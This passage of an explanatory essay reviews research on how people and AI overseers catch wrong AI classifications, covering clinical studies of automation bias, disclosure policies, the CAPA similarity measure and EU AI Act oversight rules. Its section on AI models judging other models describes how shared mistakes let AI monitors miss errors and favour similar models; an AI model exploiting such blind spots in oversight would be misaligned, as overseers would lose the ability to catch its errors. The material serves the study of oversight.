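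Tsai and colleagues found that pharmacists shifted 19% to 26% of their fixations (moments when the gaze stays still) to the aid's displays. With the plot, they looked at the filled bottle for a median of 0.92 seconds, compared with 0.80 seconds with the other aid or no aid. But according to the decisions paper, pharmacists with the plot decided 0.3 to 1.9 seconds faster than those with the other aid, depending on the type of trial. Both results can be true because looking at the bottle took up only part of the decision time. Age may also have played a role, as the plot group was about seven years younger on average. With only 15 people in each group, it is hard to separate the effect of the plot from differences between the pharmacists.

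### Choosing what the AI should disclose

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025, revised August 2026) develops a method for calculating how much an AI should disclose and when it should decide alone. The experiment used two categories, true and false. Participants judged statements with help from GPT-4o, a leading model in 2024, and could also search the web.

The method depends on a function V(x), the chance that a person judges a statement correctly after seeing that the AI gives it probability x of being true. If the AI's probabilities are accurate, the AI alone is right with probability x or 1 − x, whichever is larger. The best policy can then let the AI decide whenever this probability exceeds V(x) and give the other statements to people.

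To estimate V, the researchers had 1,501 people judge 30 statements each. When the AI's probability was 50%, people were right 62% of the time, so they improved on the AI's accuracy. When it was below 33% or above 69%, people did worse than the AI would have done alone. The researchers then tested five policies on new participants.

| Who decides | What people see | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|
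| People decide everything | no AI probability for the statement | 68.9% |
| People decide everything | the AI's exact probability | 72.3% |
| People decide everything | one of three probabilities: 24%, 57% or 81% | 72.5% |
| AI decides when confident, people decide the rest | no AI probability for the statement | 74.7% |
| AI decides when confident, people decide the rest | the AI's exact probability | 74.9% |

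The AI alone would have been right 73.3% of the time. People who made every decision did as well with three levels of confidence as with exact probabilities. Showing people the AI's probability hardly helped when the AI decided the cases it was confident about and left them the rest, because a probability near 50% contains little information.

People seem to have given the AI too little weight mainly because they were overconfident in their own judgment. Of the statements participants rated as certainly false, 29% were true. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that correcting this overconfidence would raise accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, while correcting distrust of the AI would add only 0.1. A clearer display of the AI's confidence would therefore address distrust, which is the smaller problem. This may differ for professionals, since the paper cites earlier work in which radiologists mainly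 undervalued the AI.

The paper also predicts accuracy with GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model with web access. The model alone was right on 86.4% of statements. Predicted accuracy is 83.0% if people make every decision after seeing its probabilities, and 86.7% under the best mixed policy. No participants worked with the newer model, so the predictions assume that people would respond to a given probability as they did in 2024. They might trust it more if they knew the source was better.

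Agarwal and colleagues show in theory how to extend the method to more categories, but estimating V would be much harder. There are 11 ways to divide the probability between two categories in steps of ten percentage points, 66 for three categories and 8,008 for seven. The method also assumes that the wording of the information doesn't matter, and participants always saw a number. So the experiment tests how much to disclose, but not whether people use a label, a set and a list of probabilities equally well.

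### The case for a single label

One argument for single labels is that they take less time to read. A driver with a second or two to react can't study a list of possible objects. Repeated delays also add up in less urgent work. The decisions paper on pharmacists reports that an average community pharmacy fills about 1,215 prescriptions a week, so one extra second per bottle would add about 20 minutes a week. Single labels may also make responsibility clearer. If the aid's label is "mole" and the doctor signs off on it, anyone can see later what each of them got wrong. If a list counts as correct whenever it includes the true diagnosis, developers have an incentive to make lists longer, because a list of every diagnosis is never wrong.

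Cresswell and colleagues found no consistent effect of sets on response times, though in the task with names, people given conformal sets were faster than those given lists of three or no help. On responsibility, a hospital can record the doctor's final diagnosis whatever the aid displays. It can also hold developers to a limit on how long sets can be and a target for how often they include the correct diagnosis. A single label may hide information that matters for blame. If the aid was only 55% sure of "mole" and didn't show that figure, the doctor's mistake will look less excusable in the record than it was.

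Conformal prediction offers a compromise, because it shows one category when only one passes the cutoff and several when more do. But a doctor may then take a single label as a sign that the aid has ruled out every other category. In the example where the aid gave single labels to 80% of lesions, one in eight of those labels could be wrong despite the 90% guarantee, and a doctor would have less reason to question them than if the aid always showed just one label.

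## Whether overseers catch and correct wrong categories

To correct a wrong label, an overseer has to notice that it is wrong and then find the right one. Suppose an AI tool for classifying lesions gives 100 wrong labels. A doctor notices 60 of them and finds the right category for 70% of those, so she corrects 42.

share repaired = share noticed × share of those relabelled correctly = 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42

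The doctor accepts 40 of the remaining 58 errors without objection. In the other 18, she knows that the aid is wrong but chooses another wrong label or can't decide. If she can send those patients to a specialist, noticing the error is still useful. But if the clinic acts on whatever label she enters, an error she noticed can do as much harm as one she missed.

With only two categories, the same doctor would repair all 60 errors she noticed, so two-category experiments measure only whether people notice errors. Their catch rates probably overestimate how many errors people would repair with more categories.

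An overseer can also change correct labels to wrong ones. If the aid made its 100 errors in 1,000 labels and the doctor wrongly changes 3% of the 900 correct ones, she adds 27 errors, leaving 85 in total. Accuracy then rises only from 90% to 91.5%. If she wrongly changes 5%, she adds 45 errors and the total is 103, more than the 100 without her. Signal detection theory would describe her noticing with a hit rate of 60% and a false-alarm rate of 3% or 5%, but it has no measure for the 70% of noticed errors that she corrects.

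### Radiologists and plaque types

A study with six categories comes closer to the doctor's task. In *Large language model assistance for report-based carotid plaque AHA classification*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested radiologists on carotid plaques, which are deposits in the walls of arteries that supply the brain and can cause a stroke if they break up. Radiologists sort these plaques into types I–II (which here includes a normal artery), III, IV–V, VI, VII and VIII. Type VI plaques have bleeding inside them or a damaged surface, and carry a higher risk of stroke.

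Two junior radiologists, with four to five years of experience, and two senior ones, with seven to nine, classified 400 arteries from 200 patients. They saw the written MRI reports but not the images. They first worked alone, then repeated the task with help from each of two language models, Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-R1, with six weeks between the two aided rounds. Qwen3-8B is small enough for a hospital to run on its own computers, while DeepSeek-R1 is more than 80 times as large. Both models were given the official criteria in their instructions and explained their answers. An answer counted as correct if it matched the experts' agreed reading of the report's text.

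| Share of arteries classified correctly | Junior radiologists | Senior radiologists | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 61.8% | 77.0% | |
| Qwen3-8B | 83.1% | 87.5% | 81.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 87.8% | 92.3% | 87.4% |

Both models helped everyone, and the juniors gained most. But the juniors using DeepSeek-R1 were hardly more accurate than the model alone, so on balance they added almost nothing as overseers. The seniors added about five points. This comparison is rough because the figures for the models alone come from a larger set of 866 arteries that includes the 400.

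The juniors' most common mistake without AI was classifying a type VI plaque as type IV–V, which could leave a dangerous plaque without the closer evaluation it needs. They did this in 88 of their 800 readings, and DeepSeek-R1 cut the number to 21. Among the seniors, it fell from 58 to 18. DeepSeek-R1 also helped with the opposite error. In one case, a junior radiologist had classified a plaque as type VI, and DeepSeek-R1 cited the report's description of an intact surface with no ulceration as support for type IV–V.

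However, the junior radiologists got 33 of their 800 readings right without AI but wrong with it. Wang and colleagues don't say which model the radiologists were using, but the other figures in the paper fit DeepSeek-R1. If so, the readings changed as follows.

| Junior radiologists | Right with AI | Wrong with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Right without AI | 461 | 33 |
| Wrong without AI | 241 | 65 |

The juniors gained about seven right answers for every one they lost. In 12 of the 33 losses, they classified a type IV–V plaque as type VI. In six they classified type I–II as type III, and in four they classified type VI as type IV–V. Most of the losses were therefore confusions between neighbouring types, typically where the report was ambiguous or the plaque had features of both. In these losses, the juniors wrongly upgraded plaques to type VI more often than they missed type VI plaques, and a wrong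 upgrade is probably less harmful than a miss.

### Errors that look plausible

These results suggest that overseers are worst at catching errors that look reasonable. If a model labeled a normal artery type VI, the radiologist would find nothing in the report to support that label. But if it labels a borderline IV–V plaque type VI, she can probably find a phrase in the report that fits, and the model's explanation will point her to it. She then has little reason to object, even if she would have given the right answer on her own.

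The figure of 33 in 800 may also understate this weakness, because the model labeled most of the 800 readings correctly. DeepSeek-R1 alone was wrong on 12.6% of arteries, which would be about 100 of the 800 readings. If the juniors would have been right on 62% of those without help, as they were overall, they would have had about 62 right answers, and the 33 they lost would be more than half. They were probably right less often on arteries that were difficult for the model, which would make the share even higher.

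This estimate assumes that all 33 followed a wrong label from the model, but the paper doesn't report whether they did. People also change their minds about borderline cases when they read them again weeks later. A second round without AI would have shown how many right answers the juniors would have changed to wrong ones anyway.

That missing round also means that practice may account for some of the later improvement, since everyone worked alone first. The experts and the models both applied the written criteria to the same reports, so the scores measure how well people followed the criteria, not whether the artery contained a type VI plaque. There were only two radiologists at each level, so the gap between juniors and seniors could also reflect differences between individuals.

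*Augmentation or erosion?* describes another test with several categories. Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on the standard BI-RADS scale while seeing suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build the system's credibility, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
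|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The last column is the share of wrong suggestions that ended in a right rating, so it corresponds to the 42% in the invented example. It doesn't separate noticing that a suggestion is wrong from choosing the right category instead. An inexperienced radiologist who rejected half of the wrong suggestions but usually chose another wrong category could get the same score as one who rejected only a fifth but always chose the right category. Researchers could distinguish these cases by reporting how often the final rating matched the wrong suggestion.

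Wang and colleagues recommend warnings that the model's answers are only suggestions, closer review of borderline cases, and regular audits of cases where the radiologist and the model disagree. These audits would miss the most worrying cases, where a radiologist gives up a right answer for the model's wrong one, because the two agree in the final record. To catch them, hospitals would need to record what the radiologist thought before seeing the model's answer, or audit some agreements too.

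### Learning from evidence against the AI

A doctor who accepts a wrong label without noticing may still discover the error later from the patient's outcome. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested whether physicians learn this way. An AI system had supposedly classified 60 fictitious patients, half as "highly sensitive" to a new drug and half as "lowly sensitive". The labels were meaningless because the drug worked equally well in both groups. For each patient, physicians decided whether to give the drug and then saw whether the patient recovered.

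In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, so its true effectiveness was 50 on a scale from 0 to 100. In the second, with 118 physicians, 70% recovered with or without the drug, so its true effectiveness was 0.

| | Experiment 1: "highly sensitive" | Experiment 1: "lowly sensitive" | Experiment 2: "highly sensitive" | Experiment 2: "lowly sensitive" |
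|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients given the drug | 89% | 56% | 78% | 37% |
| Physicians' estimate of its effectiveness | 69.5 | 51.0 | 67.6 | 47.2 |
| True effectiveness | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |

The physicians followed the labels and still believed them after 60 patients. In the second experiment, they also concluded that a useless drug worked. An earlier study by the same research group found the same pattern among members of the public, so medical training doesn't seem to have protected the physicians.

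Part of the explanation may be that following a wrong label can produce evidence for it. In the first experiment, physicians gave the drug to more of the "highly sensitive" patients, so more of those patients recovered:

"highly sensitive": 0.89 × 70% + 0.11 × 20% ≈ 65%

"lowly sensitive": 0.56 × 70% + 0.44 × 20% ≈ 48%

A physician who compared the two groups' recovery rates would have thought the AI was right, even though her own prescribing had created the difference. To see the error, she had to compare treated and untreated patients within each group, but she left only about three of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients untreated.

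In the second experiment, recovery didn't depend on the drug, so the two groups recovered equally often. But physicians saw about 16 "highly sensitive" patients recover after taking the drug and only about eight "lowly sensitive" ones. Anyone who counted these recoveries and ignored the patients who recovered without treatment would have been misled. In line with this, physicians who gave the drug more often thought it more effective, although Vinas and colleagues note that this correlation can't prove the cause.

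In the first experiment, neither the physicians' views on AI in general nor their ratings of this system's reliability significantly predicted how often they gave the drug.

Vinas and colleagues accept that following the labels could have been sensible. The disease was invented, the physicians knew nothing else about the patients, and nobody told them the system was untested. Doctors also learn to follow established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to. This defence is stronger for the early prescriptions than for the final estimates, since by then each physician had seen 60 outcomes. It is weakest in the second experiment, where patients who went without the drug did just as well as those who took it.

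The system had two labels, and the physicians chose between two options. With five levels of sensitivity, there would be only 12 of the 60 patients at each level, so physicians would have even less evidence about each label.

### Nurses and a prediction on the screen

The physicians had to collect their evidence over many patients. In *Empirically derived evaluation requirements for responsible deployments of AI in safety-critical settings*, Morey, Rayo and Woods (2025) studied an easier situation, in which people could see the evidence against the AI as they decided. The participants were 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses. According to Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025), each reviewed ten patients' vital signs and laboratory results, and rated from 0 to 10 their concern that each patient was heading for an emergency.

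Depending on the condition, participants had no AI help, a percentage showing the AI's prediction of an emergency, notes marking the relevant data, or both the percentage and the notes. The prediction covered only two outcomes, emergency or no emergency.

Accurate predictions improved participants' performance by 50% to 60%, while the most inaccurate ones reduced it by more than 100%. Performance could fall that far if the measure can go below zero. For example, the measure might compare participants' concern for emergency patients with their concern for stable ones, and a negative score would then mean they worried more about the stable patients.

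The notes hardly helped, even when they didn't support the prediction. Rayo said the prediction, which appeared as a solid red bar, "swept everything else away". So putting contrary evidence on the same screen isn't enough to make people notice an error. The result is also a reason not to rely on explanations to protect overseers, at least when a single prominent number is shown alongside them.

Morey and colleagues recommend testing people and AI together on cases where the AI does well, moderately and badly. Average performance over ordinary cases could look good because the AI is usually right, without showing how people behave when it is wrong. By the same reasoning, tests of a classifier with several categories would include cases of each dangerous confusion.

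### Whether "automation bias" is the right name

Researchers often call this behaviour automation bias. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues used the term for the results of a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. For half of the physicians, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors. The physicians named their own diagnoses, so many wrong answers were possible.

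| | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points |
| Top diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points |

The average understates the effect of a wrong recommendation, because half of the cases in the second group had no errors. If the errors affected only the cases that contained them, the reasoning score fell by about 28 points in those cases. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of physicians in each group consulted the advice.

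Zwaan and colleagues object that "automation bias" misnames this effect. The trial's design supports their objection, because no group worked without AI. The difference between the groups therefore combines the benefit of right advice with the harm of wrong advice. It would be entirely benefit if physicians would have scored 73% alone, and entirely harm if they would have scored 85%. Their unaided score was probably somewhere in between, but the trial didn't measure it.

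Whether these errors count as automation bias also depends on the definition. *Trust or Verify?* (2025), the trial's protocol, defines automation bias as a tendency to over-rely on technological suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* defines it more strictly, as accepting automated recommendations while disregarding information that contradicts them. A physician who has never seen a rare disease and accepts a convincing wrong diagnosis may have no such information to disregard. She might have made the same mistake on advice from a colleague or a textbook, so to show that automation matters, researchers would have to give some physicians the wrong advice under a colleague's name. The nurses' behaviour fits the stricter definition better because the contradictory data were on their screens.

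The remedy depends on why physicians miss errors. Training or a different display might help if they ignore evidence they already have. But if they lack the knowledge to see that a diagnosis is wrong, they need a second opinion or another test, because a reminder to be sceptical won't supply that knowledge. Training alone didn't remove the problem in this trial, but because every physician took the course, the trial can't show whether they would have done worse without it. In Matzen and colleagues' two-category search task, warnings helped somewhat, but participants still missed many errors.

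### When the overseer is another AI model

Another AI model could also give a second opinion, and it can check far more outputs than a person can. It helps only if it doesn't make the same mistakes as the first model. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to measure how much models' mistakes overlap.

They start from an existing measure called error consistency. It takes the share of cases on which two models are both right or both wrong, and corrects it for chance with the formula for Cohen's kappa. The share expected by chance is

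expected = a₁·a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)

Here a₁ and a₂ are the two models' accuracies. Error consistency counts any two wrong answers as agreement, even if one model labels a melanoma as a mole and the other labels it as a keratosis.

Goel and colleagues' measure, CAPA (chance adjusted probabilistic agreement), counts only identical answers as agreement. When each model gives a single answer from K options, the observed value becomes the share of cases on which the answers match. The expected value becomes

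expected = a₁·a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂) / (K − 1)

The factor 1/(K − 1) is the chance that two wrong answers match, as in the earlier calculation for a doctor and an aid. With two options, this factor is 1, so both formulas give the same result.

Suppose a lesion aid and a checking model each classify 100 lesions into five categories, and each is right on 80. They are both right on 70 and both wrong on 10. The table compares what happens if the two give the same wrong label for each of those 10 lesions with what happens if they give different wrong labels.

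| | Same wrong label | Different wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| Error consistency | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| CAPA | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| Aid's errors that produce a disagreement | 10 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Aid's errors for which the checker has the right label | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |

CAPA differs between the two columns, but error consistency doesn't. Half of the aid's errors pass without a warning if the models share their wrong labels, whereas every error produces a disagreement that a person can investigate if their wrong labels differ. This doesn't affect relabelling, because the checker supplies the right answer for the same 10 lesions in both columns.

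CAPA can also use the probability that each model gives to every option, instead of only its top answer. The observed agreement on a case is then the chance that the two models would match if each picked an answer at random according to its probabilities:

observed = average of Σ p₁(o)·p₂(o)

This avoids treating two models as opposites when one gives "mole" 51% and "melanoma" 49% and the other gives the reverse. However, a low score can result from uncertain predictions instead of different mistakes. For example, two identical models that always split their probability evenly between two options would score 0.

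The formula for chance also assumes that a model's wrong answers spread evenly over the options. This is reasonable for the paper's multiple-choice questions, where option B means something different each time, but less so for a lesion aid, because melanomas look more like moles than like most other lesions. Two aids could then share wrong labels just because the same pair of categories is hard to separate. Goel and colleagues give an extension for classification, but an overseer is equally unable to see a shared mistake whatever its cause.

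### How similar models judge each other

Goel and colleagues tested whether similarity between models affects oversight by having nine language models judge the answers of 39 models to difficult exam questions. The judges had to accept or reject each answer without seeing the correct one. They gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own. This was partly because the similar models also tended to be more accurate, but the relationship remained after controlling for accuracy, with correlations between 0.35 and 0.65 depending on the judge.

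In one example, the judge Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, Qwen2.5-7B was right 41% of the time and Llama-3.1-70B 51%, so the judge ranked the two models in the wrong order. Using a judge from a different developer doesn't fully solve this, because models from different developers can make similar mistakes.

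Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models from a public leaderboard and found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. If that continues, AI overseers will miss more of the remaining errors as those errors become harder for people to find. But the models are now old, and the paper doesn't establish why similarity rises with capability or show that it causes the judges' bias. To test whether it does, researchers would need to make a model less similar to its judge without making it less capable, which nobody yet knows how to do reliably.

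Similarity also matters when one model labels the data that another learns from. In Goel and colleagues' tests, large models trained on the labels of smaller ones improved more on tasks where the two had made different mistakes before training. The large models often gave right answers where the smaller ones were wrong, so errors in the labeling model don't automatically pass to the model it trains.

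### What EU law asks of providers and overseers

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, sets rules on accuracy and human oversight for "high-risk" AI systems, including many medical devices. The rules don't apply yet. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law that took effect on July 27, 2026 moved the start of the high-risk duties to December 2, 2027 for uses that the Act lists directly, such as hiring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. A lesion aid sold as a medical device would normally fall under the later date.

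Article 15 requires high-risk systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy and perform consistently throughout their life. The provider must state the level of accuracy and the relevant metrics in the instructions for use. The article doesn't specify which metrics are relevant, and leaves the Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods.

Under Article 13, the instructions must also describe the system's limitations and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect its accuracy or lead to risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. Where appropriate, they must report how well the system performs for the particular groups of people on whom it will be used, such as older patients. This requirement does not cover performance for each output category, such as melanoma.

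None of these articles expressly requires providers to report errors by category, so a provider could state that its lesion aid is 90% accurate and leave out the confusion matrix. Arguably, this wouldn't always be enough. If the provider knows that the aid labels half of all melanomas as moles, that is a limitation with an obvious risk to health, and a doctor can hardly interpret the label "mole" properly without knowing it. But the articles' wording is general, and a provider could read it more narrowly.

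Article 14 requires that a system's design allow its overseers, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to understand its limits, monitor it for anomalies, remain aware of automation bias, interpret its output correctly, and stop it or override its output. Most of these requirements concern noticing an error and preventing its effects. The article lets an overseer reverse an output but doesn't address whether she can find the right category, and it sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch.

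When a system identifies people remotely from biometric data such as their faces, Article 14 requires two competent people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border uses. The second check adds little if both people tend to confuse the same faces, and the article doesn't require anyone to measure how often that happens.

Buyers can ask for more than the law requires. Before buying, a hospital could require the confusion matrix and the results of a trial in which doctors like its own check the aid's labels, including wrong ones. For each dangerous confusion, the results should include how many errors the doctors noticed and how many they relabelled correctly.
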